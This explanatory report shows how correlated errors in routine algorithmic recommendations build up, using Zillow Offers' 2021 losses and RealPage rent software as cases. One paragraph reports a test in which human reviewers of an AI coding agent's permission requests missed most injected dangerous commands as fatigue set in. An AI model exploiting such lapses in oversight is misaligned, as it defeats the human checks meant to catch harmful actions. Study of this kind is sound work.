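# How thousands of routine algorithmic recommendations steer firms into large consequences

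## How small errors add up and why checking single decisions can miss them

An algorithmic recommendation is a specific output of software, such as a price, a date or a line of code, that a person or a firm's own rule may accept or reject. Firms receive many of them. A pricing program proposes a rent for each vacant flat, a health insurer's system estimates a discharge date for each patient, and a coding assistant suggests successive changes to a program. Each recommendation is minor, and staff accept most of them with little thought, usually with good reason, since most are about right.

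Large losses can follow when many algorithmic recommendations are wrong in the same direction. The property company Zillow bought thousands of homes in 2021 for more than it could resell them for, and tenants have sued landlords over rents that came from shared software. A purchase price that is 4% too high rarely looks wrong to the person who approves it, but ten thousand such purchases can cost a firm more than $100 million. A review of single decisions checks each one on its own facts, so it can pass a set of purchases that would fail badly in a review of the total, which looks at the average, sum or trend of many decisions.

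### Recommendations, acceptance and overrides

An algorithm can predict that a defendant has a 12% chance of missing a court date, but somebody has to choose what action to recommend at that level of risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies Kentucky, where judges already had a risk score for each defendant when a new policy in June 2011 began to recommend against money bail (a sum the defendant must post to leave jail) for low and moderate scores. After allowing for judges who had not looked at the scores before, Albright estimated that the recommendation by itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off. Albright's favoured explanation, which the data fit but do not prove, is that judges who follow official advice get less of the blame if a released defendant is rearrested.

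The Kentucky estimate measures steering, the difference between what decision-makers did with the recommendations and what they would have done without them. Steering is hard to observe because nobody sees the decisions they would have made without the recommendations. Firms more often report an acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that staff followed, but this rate depends on what the firm counts as an override, a decision by staff to depart from the recommendation. If the software proposes a rent of $2,000 and the manager sets $1,990, the firm could count that as an acceptance under a loose definition or an override under a strict one.

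Estimates of an algorithm's influence also depend on which cases are counted. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, first alone and then with an AI system's opinion. They initially disagreed with the system in 499 cases and adopted its diagnosis in 395 of those (79%). In the other 801, they had already reached the same diagnosis on their own, so their agreement is not evidence that the system influenced them.

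Auto-accept is a setting that applies recommendations within chosen limits without anyone reviewing them. Advertisers on Google's platform can turn it on for chosen types of recommendation, such as adding keywords or changing the bidding strategy. According to Google's *About applying recommendations automatically*, the changes then take effect regularly and advertisers can see a history of them afterwards, but budget increases are not applied automatically.

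### Why staff tend to accept

Lack of time is the most obvious reason. A manager with 300 prices to confirm before lunch can give each one only a few seconds. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found in interviews that people checked AI output less when they were in a hurry, and less again after it had repeatedly served them well. People who see a system do well will reasonably accept more of its recommendations. In the ear study, clinicians who switched to the system's diagnosis were right 96% of the time, while those who rejected it were right only 32% of the time.

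Rejecting a recommendation also often takes more effort than accepting it. Many firms ask staff for a written reason when they override a recommendation but not when they accept one. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a mild version of this on 2,784 online workers, who judged whether figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company emissions tables were correct. Some workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the others and let more wrong ones through. The effect was small, and overall accuracy did not fall, because these workers also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Justifying an override to a supervisor is presumably a heavier burden than typing a number, but the experiment did not measure how much heavier.

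The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias in 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate in view. The AI improved their estimates overall, but in about 7% of the aided judgments, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it made the experts rely more on the AI, and the errors became larger.

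Long streams of requests seem to dull attention further. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a tool in which an AI model writes and runs code and asks the user's permission at many steps. Users approved 97% of single permission requests but rejected 39% of whole plans. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check, and the testers had no code of their own at stake. Working programmers may therefore stop more of the dangerous commands, but these caveats don't as easily explain the decline within a session.

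People seldom copy or ignore numerical advice outright; they usually move part of the way toward it. Psychologists measure this by the weight of advice, w = (F − I)/(A − I), where I is the person's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final judgment. A w of 0 means the person kept their estimate, and a w of 1 means they adopted the advice in full. In the pathology experiment, the AI's figure counted for nearly as much as the expert's own. Solving for F gives F = (1 − w)I + wA, so if people's own estimates are sound and every piece of advice is 4% too high, every decision comes out 4w% too high. Staff who move halfway toward the advice halve the error to 2%, but they all still err in the same direction.

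Small errors add up when they tend in the same direction, whereas random errors largely cancel over many decisions. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work on text annotation in which people who corrected machine suggestions made systematic errors, while people who worked alone made errors closer to random.

### Three ways in which small errors accumulate

A shared error pushes many recommendations the same way, and the simplest way for it to build up is repetition. Old sales data may make a valuation model's estimates a few percent too high everywhere. An overlay, which is an adjustment a firm adds by rule to a model's output, may also introduce the same error across many decisions. The total loss is the error multiplied by the number of decisions.

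Errors grow faster when each accepted output becomes the starting point for the next one. If software raises a price by half a percent too much every week and staff accept each increase, the price will be 29.6% too high after a year, compared with 26% if the errors didn't compound. On a $2,000 price, the weekly error grows from $10 to about $13. Someone who compares each week's price only with the previous week's never sees a change larger than half a percent.

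Errors can also spread through the data a firm uses to train its model. Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, studied the Zestimate, the automated home valuation that Zillow shows buyers and sellers. They found that raising a home's displayed estimate by $10,000 raises its expected sale price by $1,500, and that a sale price $10,000 higher raises the estimates of about 25 similar homes by $2,000 or more each. If both effects are proportional, a $10,000 error in one estimate adds only about $300 to the estimate of each of those 25 homes once the first one sells, but $7,500 in all.

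In Malik and Manzoor's mathematical model, errors in the estimates for single homes fade because sellers have other sources of information. Confidence in the estimates, however, reinforces itself. As sale prices drift towards the estimates, the estimates look more accurate than they are, and buyers and sellers rely on them more. If nothing interrupts this process in the model, prices eventually lose all connection to what people would otherwise have paid. Malik and Manzoor's data support the two links in this chain but not the final outcome.

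Errors also accumulate across firms when many of them take recommendations from one source. Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for a domain where a single algorithm makes all the decisions. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan that overall welfare can fall when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, even if it is better than any alternative available to each of them, because their errors then coincide. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject a good applicant one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all five reject her about once in 100,000 cases, but if they share one model, all five reject her one time in ten. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) similarly argues that when errors are correlated, trying again elsewhere protects people far less than it appears to.

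Researchers disagree about how much harm algorithmic monoculture does. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that it raises the risk of shutting the same people out everywhere, though Raghavan also contributed to the 2021 result. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* simulates a freight market in which prices and capacities respond to what the algorithms do. The algorithms agreed to an extreme degree on the first day, but how long this lasted depended on the market's rules. Buying from several suppliers only partly solves the problem, at least when the recommendations come from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that such models agree with one another more than they agree with the truth, especially if they are large or come from the same company.

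A reviewer inside one firm would naturally check a price against what competitors charge. But if competitors use the same software, their prices contain the same error, so the comparison won't reveal it.

### Ten thousand houses

A hypothetical firm buys 10,000 houses at $350,000 each, $3.5 billion in all, and pays what its valuation software recommends. Individual valuations vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 7%, or $24,500, which is quite good for a house-price model.

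If the errors are independent and average zero, the firm pays too much for some houses and too little for others. The standard deviation of the total error is then $24,500 times 100 (the square root of 10,000), or about $2.5 million, which is less than a tenth of one percent of what the firm spent.

If the valuations also share an upward error of 4%, or 400 basis points (hundredths of a percent), each house costs $14,000 too much on average, and the 10,000 houses together cost $140 million too much. The individual valuations are no more spread out than before.

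A reviewer checks the purchases one by one and flags any price at least 14% too high. We assume, generously, that the reviewer knows each house's true value, and that the scatter is normally distributed. Without the shared error, 14% is two standard deviations above the average, and the reviewer flags about 2% of purchases. With it, 14% is only 10 percentage points above the new average, or 1.43 standard deviations, and the reviewer flags about 8%. If the firm cancelled every flagged purchase, it would still overpay by an average of 2.9% on the other 92%, a loss of about $94 million. The reviewer correctly caught the worst prices, but most of the overpayment was on purchases whose prices were individually unremarkable.

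Lowering the threshold would catch more affected purchases but also raise many false alarms. A reviewer who flagged everything more than 4% too high would stop half of all purchases when the shared error is present and 28% when it is absent.

The average of a batch reveals the error far more clearly than a single purchase does. Over 100 purchases, the standard error of the average is 7% divided by 10, or 0.7%, so a 4% error is 5.7 standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred million batches. After those 100 purchases, the firm has lost $1.4 million, one hundredth of the eventual total. Quality engineers watch for small shifts like this with running sums of deviations. JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts* explains that these sums reveal small shifts sooner than ordinary control charts do.

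Counting the reviewer's own flags can also reveal the shared error. Among 10,000 purchases, about 230 would normally be at least 14% too high and about 230 at least 14% too low. With the shared error, the counts are roughly 770 and 50. An attentive person who handles many cases may well notice this imbalance without counting, but they are then judging the cases as a group, informally and from memory.

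### Why more decisions do not help

People often expect large numbers to smooth errors away. The expectation holds for independent errors and fails for correlated ones, and one formula covers both. Let each of N errors have variance s² (the square of the standard deviation), and let every pair of errors have correlation r, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. Then the variance of their average is

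s²[r + (1 − r)/N].

The solution to *Ex. 15.1* in the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* derives the formula from the fact that the variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are N variances of s² each and N(N − 1) covariances of rs² each. An average is the sum divided by N, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by N². This gives s²/N + rs²(N − 1)/N, which rearranges to the formula.

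As N grows, the term (1 − r)/N shrinks towards zero, while r stays the same. This is because each error has a part specific to that decision and a part shared by all the decisions. The specific parts point in different directions and cancel out, but the shared part is the same every time, so averaging ten thousand decisions leaves it unchanged. Past a certain point, another thousand decisions add to the total error but barely make the average more reliable.

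Small correlations are enough. With s at 7%, as in the house example, the standard deviations come out as follows.

| Correlation r | Average of 100 purchases | Average of 10,000 purchases | Total error on $3.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70% | 0.07% | $2.5 million |
| 0.01 | 0.99% | 0.70% | $25 million |
| 0.1 | 2.31% | 2.21% | $78 million |

If the errors on any two houses have a correlation r of 0.01, which nobody would notice by comparing pairs of houses, the uncertainty of the total over 10,000 purchases is ten times as large as it would be with independent errors. The average of those purchases is then about as reliable as the average of 100 independent ones, and with r at 0.1 it is about as reliable as the average of 10. The 4% error in the example is one draw of the part of the error that all purchases share. If that part varied between versions of the software with a standard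 deviation of 4%, and the individual parts still had a standard deviation of 7%, r would be about 0.25.

A firm cannot estimate r from a single batch of its own valuations. Every valuation in the batch contains the same common error, so the spread around the batch's average looks normal. The firm can detect this error only by comparing the valuations with something outside the model, such as the prices at which the houses later sell.

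### When outcomes come late or not at all

The weak point of this arithmetic is the outside measure, because the buyer in the example learns what a house was worth only when it resells the house. Suppose it buys 200 houses a week and takes three months to renovate and sell each one. By the first resale, it has bought 2,600 houses and overpaid by about $36 million in total. Only then can it start the test on 100 purchases, which takes less than a week to complete.

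In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) uses "blind period" for the time between a decision and the discovery of its outcome. In card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers report charges they did not make, and in clinical settings it can last months or years. Firms try to detect problems during this period by monitoring the model's inputs for changes. Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 card transactions with artificial changes added. The monitoring detected every change that altered the inputs but missed those that altered only how the inputs relate to fraud. No method that uses only inputs can detect such changes. A house buyer would face the same problem if people began to pay less for houses that look the same on paper.

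*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows how delay can keep an alarm that does use outcomes from going off. In the simulation, the alarm went off soon after a mental-health classifier began to deteriorate when outcomes were available instantly, but never went off when they arrived a month late. This is partly due to the simulation's design, since a month took up 18 of its 20 steps, but a firm that changes its software every few weeks is in much the same position.

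Late outcomes are also noisier in practice than in the example. If house prices fall by 3% overall between purchase and resale, the fall affects all 100 resales in the test, and the firm has to separate it from the fault in its software. The errors in the yardstick are then correlated too, so the standard error of 0.7% is too low.

Some outcomes are never observed, because a lender learns whether people repay only if it lent to them. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from delay, because the model's own output then determines which cases anyone can check. The house buyer has a similar problem that costs it money directly. Owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high, so the houses the firm buys tend to be ones it overvalued, and it never finds out what the others would have sold for. Even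 if the model has no shared error and its valuations are right on average across all houses, the firm can still overpay on average for the ones it buys.

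## Zillow Offers and the homes it bought for too much in 2021

Zillow runs the most visited property website in the United States, and until 2018 it earned most of its money from advertising and referral fees from estate agents. In April of that year it started Zillow Offers, a business that bought homes from owners who wanted a quick sale, made small repairs and resold them. Such companies are called iBuyers, short for instant buyers. Two rivals, Opendoor and Offerpad, had started in 2014 and 2015. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, wanted to catch up with them, and in 2019 he set a goal of buying and selling 5,000 homes a month within five years.

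Zillow closed the business in November 2021, and much of the public detail about what went wrong comes from investors who sued the company. Lead plaintiff Jeremy Jaeger's *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022) combines Zillow's published figures with press reports and interviews with five unnamed former employees. Their accounts are detailed and mostly agree, but they serve one side of a lawsuit that never went to trial.

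### How Zillow made an offer

Each offer normally started from the Zestimate, the automated valuation that Zillow publishes for more than 100 million homes. When an owner asked for an offer, a pricing analyst adjusted this figure. Models then forecast how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime, and Zillow offered the price at which it expected to resell. If the owner wanted to continue, a renovation team inspected the home and Zillow subtracted the cost of repairs to reach its final offer. An owner who accepted could choose a closing date between seven and ninety days away.

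Suppose the Zestimate puts a home at $390,000 and the analyst raises it to $395,000. If the models forecast a 2% rise in prices before the resale, the initial offer is about $403,000. The inspector finds that the home needs $9,000 of repairs, so the final offer is $394,000.

A Zestimate may miss a new kitchen in one home and a damp cellar in the next, and an analyst or inspector can often correct such errors. The forecast of price growth, however, is likely to be much the same for every home in a city, so a mistake in it affects them all.

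On 25 February 2021, Zillow began using the Zestimate as its opening offer in some markets. Owners there who looked up their home saw a live cash offer, and by June about 900,000 homes in 23 markets were eligible. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2022), an early ruling in Jaeger's case, describes this change as removing the pricing expert from the process. Analysts clearly kept pricing other homes, since one of Jaeger's witnesses was doing so that autumn, and an inspection still came before the final offer. But an inspector who lists repairs might not notice that a home is worth less for another reason, such as a noisy road.

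### A target of 2% either way

Zillow aimed to average a gain or loss of no more than 2% per home, before interest. It planned to earn its money from transaction fees and from services such as title insurance. According to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation quoted in Jaeger's complaint, the company wanted to limit its profit to 2% because owners who felt underpaid might discourage others from selling to it.

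In autumn 2021 Zillow tried to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or an average of $400,000 each. Overpaying by 4% for a home at that price costs $16,000, enough to move it from the top of the target range to the bottom. Zillow also told employees that holding a home cost about $225 a day, so a five-week wait for a painter cost nearly $8,000, or about 2% of the price.

A business with a thin margin also has to sell a very large number of homes to be worthwhile. At Barton's goal of $20 billion in yearly revenue, each percentage point of pricing error shared by all the homes would amount to $200 million a year.

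### Too much profit and too few homes

Zillow Offers started 2021 with profits that were too high. It had made an average profit of 6.68% before interest on the homes it sold in the last quarter of 2020, and the next two quarters were nearly as profitable.

| Quarter of 2021 | Homes bought | Homes sold | Homes held at the end | Average profit per home sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,856 | 1,965 | 1,422 | 5.49% |
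| Second | 3,805 | 2,086 | 3,142 | 5.76% |
| Third | 9,680 | 3,032 | about 9,790 | $304 million write-down |

Purchases in the first quarter fell well short of the plan. High profits and low purchases were both signs that Zillow was offering too little. A former senior data scientist told Jaeger's lawyers that the problem came up repeatedly in monthly planning meetings of about 50 people, and that the company concluded it was underestimating how fast prices were rising. By reviewing its totals, Zillow had in effect found an error shared across its offers, through which it had lost purchases rather than money.

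A senior vice president called the shortfall a "code red", and in the spring managers started a programme to speed up buying. They named it Project Ketchup because Zillow had to catch up with Opendoor. Purchases doubled in the second quarter and rose to 9,680 in the third, more than three times as many homes as Zillow sold.

On 18 October Zillow said it would sign no new contracts to buy homes that year and blamed a backlog of renovations. Two weeks later, analysts at KeyBanc, an investment bank, found that Zillow was listing 66% of its homes for less than it had paid. On 2 November Zillow said it would close Zillow Offers and lay off about a quarter of its workforce.

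Zillow also wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million, or about $31,000 for each of the 9,790 it held. The write-down allowed for selling costs, so the overpayment itself was somewhat smaller. Zillow expected to lose another $240–265 million on homes it had agreed to buy but did not yet own. An analyst put their number at 8,200, which also makes the loss about $31,000 per home. Zillow's homes segment lost $881 million in 2021, or nearly $37,000 for each home it bought that year, although this figure also includes staff, interest and other costs.

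### How purchases ran ahead of the evidence

Zillow held 3,142 homes at the start of the third quarter of 2021 and sold 3,032 during the quarter. If it had sold its oldest homes first, it would have resold none of the 9,680 homes it bought that quarter by the time the quarter ended. Some of the new homes surely sold before older ones, but by then Zillow could have learned very little from resales about the prices it paid that summer.

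The results Zillow announced on 5 August were out of date for the same reason. The 5.76% profit came from homes it sold between April and June. If Zillow again sold its oldest homes first, it had bought two-thirds of those homes before April, when its offers had barely begun to rise. That day, Barton told investors that Zillow was "back on track" for 5,000 homes a month.

A second delay came between agreeing to buy a home and owning it. Zillow stopped signing contracts in mid-October but still had to honour the ones it had signed, and it bought another 8,594 homes in the fourth quarter. More than three-quarters of its 2021 purchases therefore closed after June.

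Some signs that Zillow was overpaying appeared before the resale prices did. In the second quarter it sold 47% more homes than it had held at the start of the quarter, but in the third it sold 3% fewer than it had held at the start. On 4 October, analysts at RBC Capital Markets concluded from price cuts on Zillow's public listings in Phoenix that the company had paid too much for many of its homes there.

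The share of requests that ended in a signed agreement also rose fast in the second quarter. Zillow credited better pricing models, and some increase made sense because its earlier offers had been too low. But owners also sign more often when a company overpays, so the acceptance rate alone can't distinguish better pricing from overpayment.

### Whether prices were too hard to predict

Barton said Zillow closed the business because "we have been unable to accurately forecast future home prices". He said the business needed forecasts three to six months ahead, and the errors were too large to justify risking the company's capital.

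Zillow's figures partly support him. Its forecasts were too low in the winter and spring, and by autumn it was selling at a loss. It could lose money even while house prices were rising. National indices kept rising through 2021, but more slowly after the early summer. If a model expects prices to rise by 1.5% a month and they rise by 0.75%, its forecast for four months ahead will be about 3% too high, which is enough to turn a 2% margin into a loss.

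KeyBanc's figures for individual cities fit this pattern. Zillow had listed more than 92% of its homes in Phoenix, Mesa and San Diego for less than it paid, compared with 66% overall. Errors specific to each home would not cluster by city like this. The clusters could have come from forecasts that were too high for those cities, or from a decision to raise offers more there than elsewhere.

### Project Ketchup and its overlays

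Former staff said instead that Zillow knowingly offered more than its model and analysts estimated the homes were worth. The former data scientist said that the company began adding "gross pricing overlays" to the calculated price in late May or early June 2021. He recalled that these raised offers by about 400 basis points (4%) on average at first and by a total of 700 to 800 by July, varying by market. *The Wall Street Journal* separately reported an overlay that could add up to 7%. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington also gives a range of 400 to 800 basis points, but it took those numbers from the data scientist's account and did not check them.

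A former acquisitions analyst said that from about March, his pricing spreadsheet added an amount from the Offer Calibration System after he had finished his valuation. At first the additions were around $10,000 and affected about one offer in ten. By the summer they affected almost half of offers, and by September nine in ten. The largest addition he remembered was $100,000.

Using the numbers Zillow had in June, a manager who assumed that the spring's conditions would last could have defended these overlays, even at 8%. In the second quarter, the purchase price of a home made up 87.1% of what Zillow received for it, so paying 7–8% more would have cost Zillow 6.1–7.0% of its revenue. Subtracting that from a profit of 5.76% leaves an average loss of 0.3–1.2%, which is inside the target range.

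The conditions did not last, and in November Barton expected to lose 5–7% on the homes that Zillow held, a swing of about 12 percentage points from the second quarter. If the data scientist's numbers are right, the overlays account for a little over half of that swing. A slowdown in price growth like the one above could account for another three points. This rough reconstruction suggests that neither the overlays nor the forecasts would have done so much damage alone.

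Part of the remainder probably came from delay. Former staff said Zillow raised its final offers further by deducting less for repairs, and cut what it paid contractors by about 20%. One contractor told *Business Insider* that Redfin, another iBuyer, paid $2.25 a foot for painting, while Zillow paid $1.35. Many contractors stopped taking Zillow's jobs just as it was buying more homes than ever. In one Southeast market, a manager saw the number of homes awaiting work grow from about 700 in June to about 1,000 in September. At Zillow's own daily rate, an extra month of waiting cost up to $6,750 a home, or 1.7% of a $400,000 price.

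The witnesses disagreed about what the overlays were. The analyst believed they reflected where Zillow's machine learning team expected prices to be in 60 to 90 days, but he could not give a specific basis for this. If he was right, the overlay was itself a forecast that turned out too high, which is compatible with Barton's account. The data scientist said that Zillow left its algorithms unchanged and added to their output, and that his supervisor explained this as a greater willingness to take risks. A renovations manager also understood that the company was deliberately overpaying to gain market share. The jump in purchases is consistent with both explanations, and no jury ever saw Zillow's internal documents, which might have settled the question.

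### Which owners accept

Because owners accept high offers more readily than low ones, even an unbiased model leads to overpayment, and the amount depends on how widely its valuations scatter. Suppose that a company's offers are right on average and that the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 5%. Owners know what their homes are worth and accept only offers above that. Half of them accept, and the average overpayment on their homes is the mean of the upper half of the distribution:

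σ√(2/π) = 5% × 0.798 ≈ 4.0%.

The offers that owners accept are too high by 4% on average, or $16,000 on a $400,000 home. The offers they refuse are too low by the same average percentage, so the errors cancel out over all the offers, but the company buys only the homes whose owners accept.

An overlay makes this worse. If the average error of all offers is m, the share of owners who accept is Φ(m/σ), and the average overpayment on their homes is m + σφ(m/σ)/Φ(m/σ), where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution functions. The results below keep σ at 5%.

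| Average error of all offers | Owners who accept | Average overpayment on homes bought | Total overpayment per 1,000 offers at $400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% too low | 21% | 2.8% | $2.4 million |
| None | 50% | 4.0% | $8.0 million |
| 4% too high | 79% | 5.8% | $18.4 million |

If a company whose offers are 4% too low raises them all by 8%, it moves from the top row to the bottom and buys almost four times as many homes. The average overpayment per home only doubles, because the model had undervalued many of the additional homes, but the total overpayment grows nearly eightfold.

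Many real owners, though, will take a little less than full value to avoid viewings and months of uncertainty. If they accept anything above 95% of the true value, an unbiased company overpays by only 1.4% on average. Owners also don't know exactly what their homes are worth, which weakens the effect further.

Selection by sellers can't by itself explain the reversal in 2021. It affects every iBuyer, and it was presumably also at work in the winter, when Zillow was making more than 5% on each home. Fast-rising home prices had been covering the cost of that selection. When price growth slowed, Zillow could no longer cover it because its margin was thin and it had raised its offers.

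Economists had described this problem before Zillow encountered it. In *Why Is Intermediating Houses Difficult?*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020) found that iBuyers earned a spread of about 5% between their purchase and sale prices. The companies kept to markets where homes sell quickly and automated valuations are accurate. Buchak and colleagues explain this by the trade-off between speed and information. iBuyers provide quick offers, which can't reflect everything the owner knows. In their model, the business is profitable only for homes that are easy to value and sell.

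A company that wants to grow fast will sooner or later run out of homes that are easy to price. If the standard deviation of its errors then rises from 5% to 7% but its model is still right on average, its average overpayment rises from 4.0% to 5.6%.

### The accuracy check on refused offers

On the day Zillow began using the Zestimate as an opening offer, its chief analytics officer, Stan Humphries, told Bloomberg that when owners refused an offer and sold the usual way, their homes went for within 1% of what Zillow had offered. He gave this as evidence that the company's offers were accurate. Two weeks later, Jeremy Wacksman, the chief operating officer, said the gap was one basis point (0.01%).

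This was a sensible measure because it compares the offers with prices that other buyers paid, and it would have exposed a large error that affected all offers alike. Both men were presumably talking about averages, since no valuation model is accurate to within 1% for most individual homes.

However, the check covers only homes that Zillow did not buy. Suppose that the offers are right on average over all homes and that one owner in ten accepts. If the other nine homes sell for 1% more than Zillow offered, Zillow must have offered 9% too much for the tenth, because the errors must add up to zero. Most owners who asked Zillow for an offer turned it down, according to analysts at the brokerage Wedbush, so a small average error on refused offers could accompany a large one on accepted offers.

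Even a gap of zero would not have shown whether Zillow was overpaying for the homes it bought. It would have meant only that Zillow's offers on homes that other people later bought were right on average. To detect overpayment, Zillow needed the resale prices of its own homes. In February 2021 those prices looked excellent because the market had risen between purchase and sale.

The refused homes were also not a fully independent benchmark, because Malik and Manzoor found that the Zestimate pulls sale prices slightly towards it. More importantly, both executives spoke before the overlays were applied to most offers. Their figures may well have been true in the winter, but they were not evidence about the prices Zillow paid in the summer.

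### Opendoor and Offerpad in the same months

Opendoor grew even faster than Zillow in absolute terms. It reported buying 15,181 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and selling 5,988, with a gross margin of 8.9%. Offerpad bought 2,753 and sold 1,673, and finished the year with a small profit. Neither company took a write-down nearly as large as Zillow's.

This comparison counts against the view that house prices in 2021 were simply unpredictable. The three companies bought in many of the same cities, relied on the same kind of automated valuation and made offers to owners who had the same reasons to accept or refuse. Opendoor also bought about 2.5 homes for each one it sold that quarter, compared with Zillow's 3.2, so it faced a similar delay in finding out what its homes would resell for. Zillow presumably differed in how much it paid for homes and how slowly it renovated and resold them.

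Opendoor, though, had been in the business four years longer and may have had a more favourable mix of cities and homes. The 8.9% is a gross margin, which leaves out many of the costs that Zillow counted in its result per home, so it is not directly comparable with Zillow's 2% target.

Barton's wider point about risk looked stronger a year later. Mortgage rates rose sharply in 2022, prices fell in many of the cities where iBuyers operated, and Opendoor lost $928 million in the third quarter. No one has suggested that Opendoor had anything like Zillow's Project Ketchup. A change in the market can ruin even an iBuyer that follows its models, but in 2021 the market was still favourable enough for two of the three companies to avoid heavy losses on the homes they bought.

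### What staff noticed

Some staff reportedly knew at the time that the offers were too high. The overlay was easy to see on a single home because it appeared in the spreadsheet after the analyst's own figure. The former acquisitions analyst recalled pricing one home at $800,000 before the system added $75,000, more than 9%. He could change other values in the spreadsheet but not the overlay.

He told his manager that the additions were distorting prices, and she did not follow up. Other analysts complained to the machine learning team on Slack, and the team insisted that the system was working properly. When the data scientist asked his supervisor whether Zillow was worried about overpaying, the supervisor replied that the decision was not his. The renovations manager in the Southeast heard his superiors discuss the overpayments at regional meetings from May on. He estimated that by midsummer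 Zillow was paying $30,000 to $100,000 more than the initial Zestimate for homes there.

Zillow also reviewed individual purchases afterward. The analyst had to examine homes that had not sold after 60 or 90 days, and each time he concluded that they would have sold at his price and that the addition was to blame. He had an interest in this conclusion, because Zillow assessed him partly on the accuracy of his valuations. But if his account is even roughly right, reviews of individual purchases found the problem before Zillow Offers closed.

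The analysts could see that the company was paying more than they thought a home was worth, but not whether prices would rise enough by resale to make up the difference, which depended on the whole market. Managers had the authority to make that judgment and to remove the overlay. Their dashboard, which the data scientist's team updated daily, tracked requests, offers, acceptances and purchases against the company's goals, and all of these improved as Zillow paid more.

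Zillow's managers could also know before any resales that offers had moved above the calculated prices, because the company had set the overlays itself. But evidence of whether the extra money was justified came only months later.

### The investors' lawsuit and its settlement

On 5 August 2021, Zillow executives told shareholders that stronger pricing models explained the record purchases, but did not mention the overlays. Jaeger sued, arguing that this misled people who bought Zillow's stock between that day and 2 November, when the company announced that it would close Zillow Offers. Zillow denied committing fraud.

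In December 2022 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington allowed most of the case to proceed. At that stage a court must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that they were. The court certified the investors as a class in August 2024, and an appeals court upheld that decision a year later. The Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal in October 2026, and the trial was due to begin in September 2027.

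Zillow instead settled on 27 October 2026, agreeing to pay $212.5 million in cash, of which it expects insurers to cover about $48 million. The company admitted no wrongdoing, according to *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action* (Stempel, 2026). The investors' law firm, Hagens Berman (2026), announced that it would ask the court for preliminary approval. It had not filed that request by 29 October, according to *Zillow $212.5M Investor Settlement Over Zillow Offers* (Levine, 2026), and no report that the court had approved the deal had appeared by early December. Separate shareholder lawsuits against Zillow's officers and directors were still pending when the company settled.

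## How landlords came to follow rent recommendations

Zillow lost its own money when it overpaid for homes. A landlord who sets a rent too high loses money only if the flat stays empty too long; otherwise, the tenant pays the extra. RealPage, a software company in Texas, recommends rents to many competing landlords through two programs, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management (AIRM). Landlords use them in buildings with about 3 million flats in the United States.

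Most of the public detail about these programs comes from the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), the amended complaint in a lawsuit that the department and several states began in August 2024. It quotes internal documents and testimony, but the government's lawyers chose the quotations to win a case. RealPage settled in November 2025, and under the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) it admitted nothing and no court ruled on the facts. A judge approved the settlement in May 2026, according to Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). The government's account of how the programs work therefore remains an allegation, except where RealPage has confirmed it.

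### From lease data to a daily rent

RealPage trains AIRM's models on millions of signed leases, rental applications, renewals and cards that visitors fill out when they view a flat. One model predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a flat, and two others predict whether a current tenant will renew, according to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). RealPage retrains the models three or four times a year and uses the results for landlords across the country, so a mistake in training could cause the same error in many cities at once. YieldStar works in much the same way, but without the training.

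Both programs price floor plans, which are groups of similar flats in one building, such as all its one-bedroom flats. For each floor plan, the software picks peers, meaning nearby buildings with similar layouts and rents. The landlord can ask RealPage to add or remove some. The software then uses the peers' signed leases to calculate a lowest and a highest market rent, after discounts. Landlords can see this range but not what any one rival charges.

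Every night AIRM forecasts how many flats will become vacant and how many applications will arrive. It compares the number of leases signed so far with the number expected by that date, and if they differ, it recommends a new rent. It may also recommend a change when leasing is on track. For example, if the lowest and highest rents among the building's peers have both gone up, it recommends an increase that keeps the building at the same place in that range.

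To decide how much to change the rent, the software estimates a demand curve, which gives the number of leases the building can expect to sign at each rent. Suppose a landlord wants ten tenants for one-bedroom flats that now rent for $2,000 a month. If the curve predicts ten leases at any rent up to $2,050 but only nine at $2,100, the software can recommend $2,050 and still expect ten leases. RealPage told one landlord that such estimates could turn a $10 increase into a $50 one.

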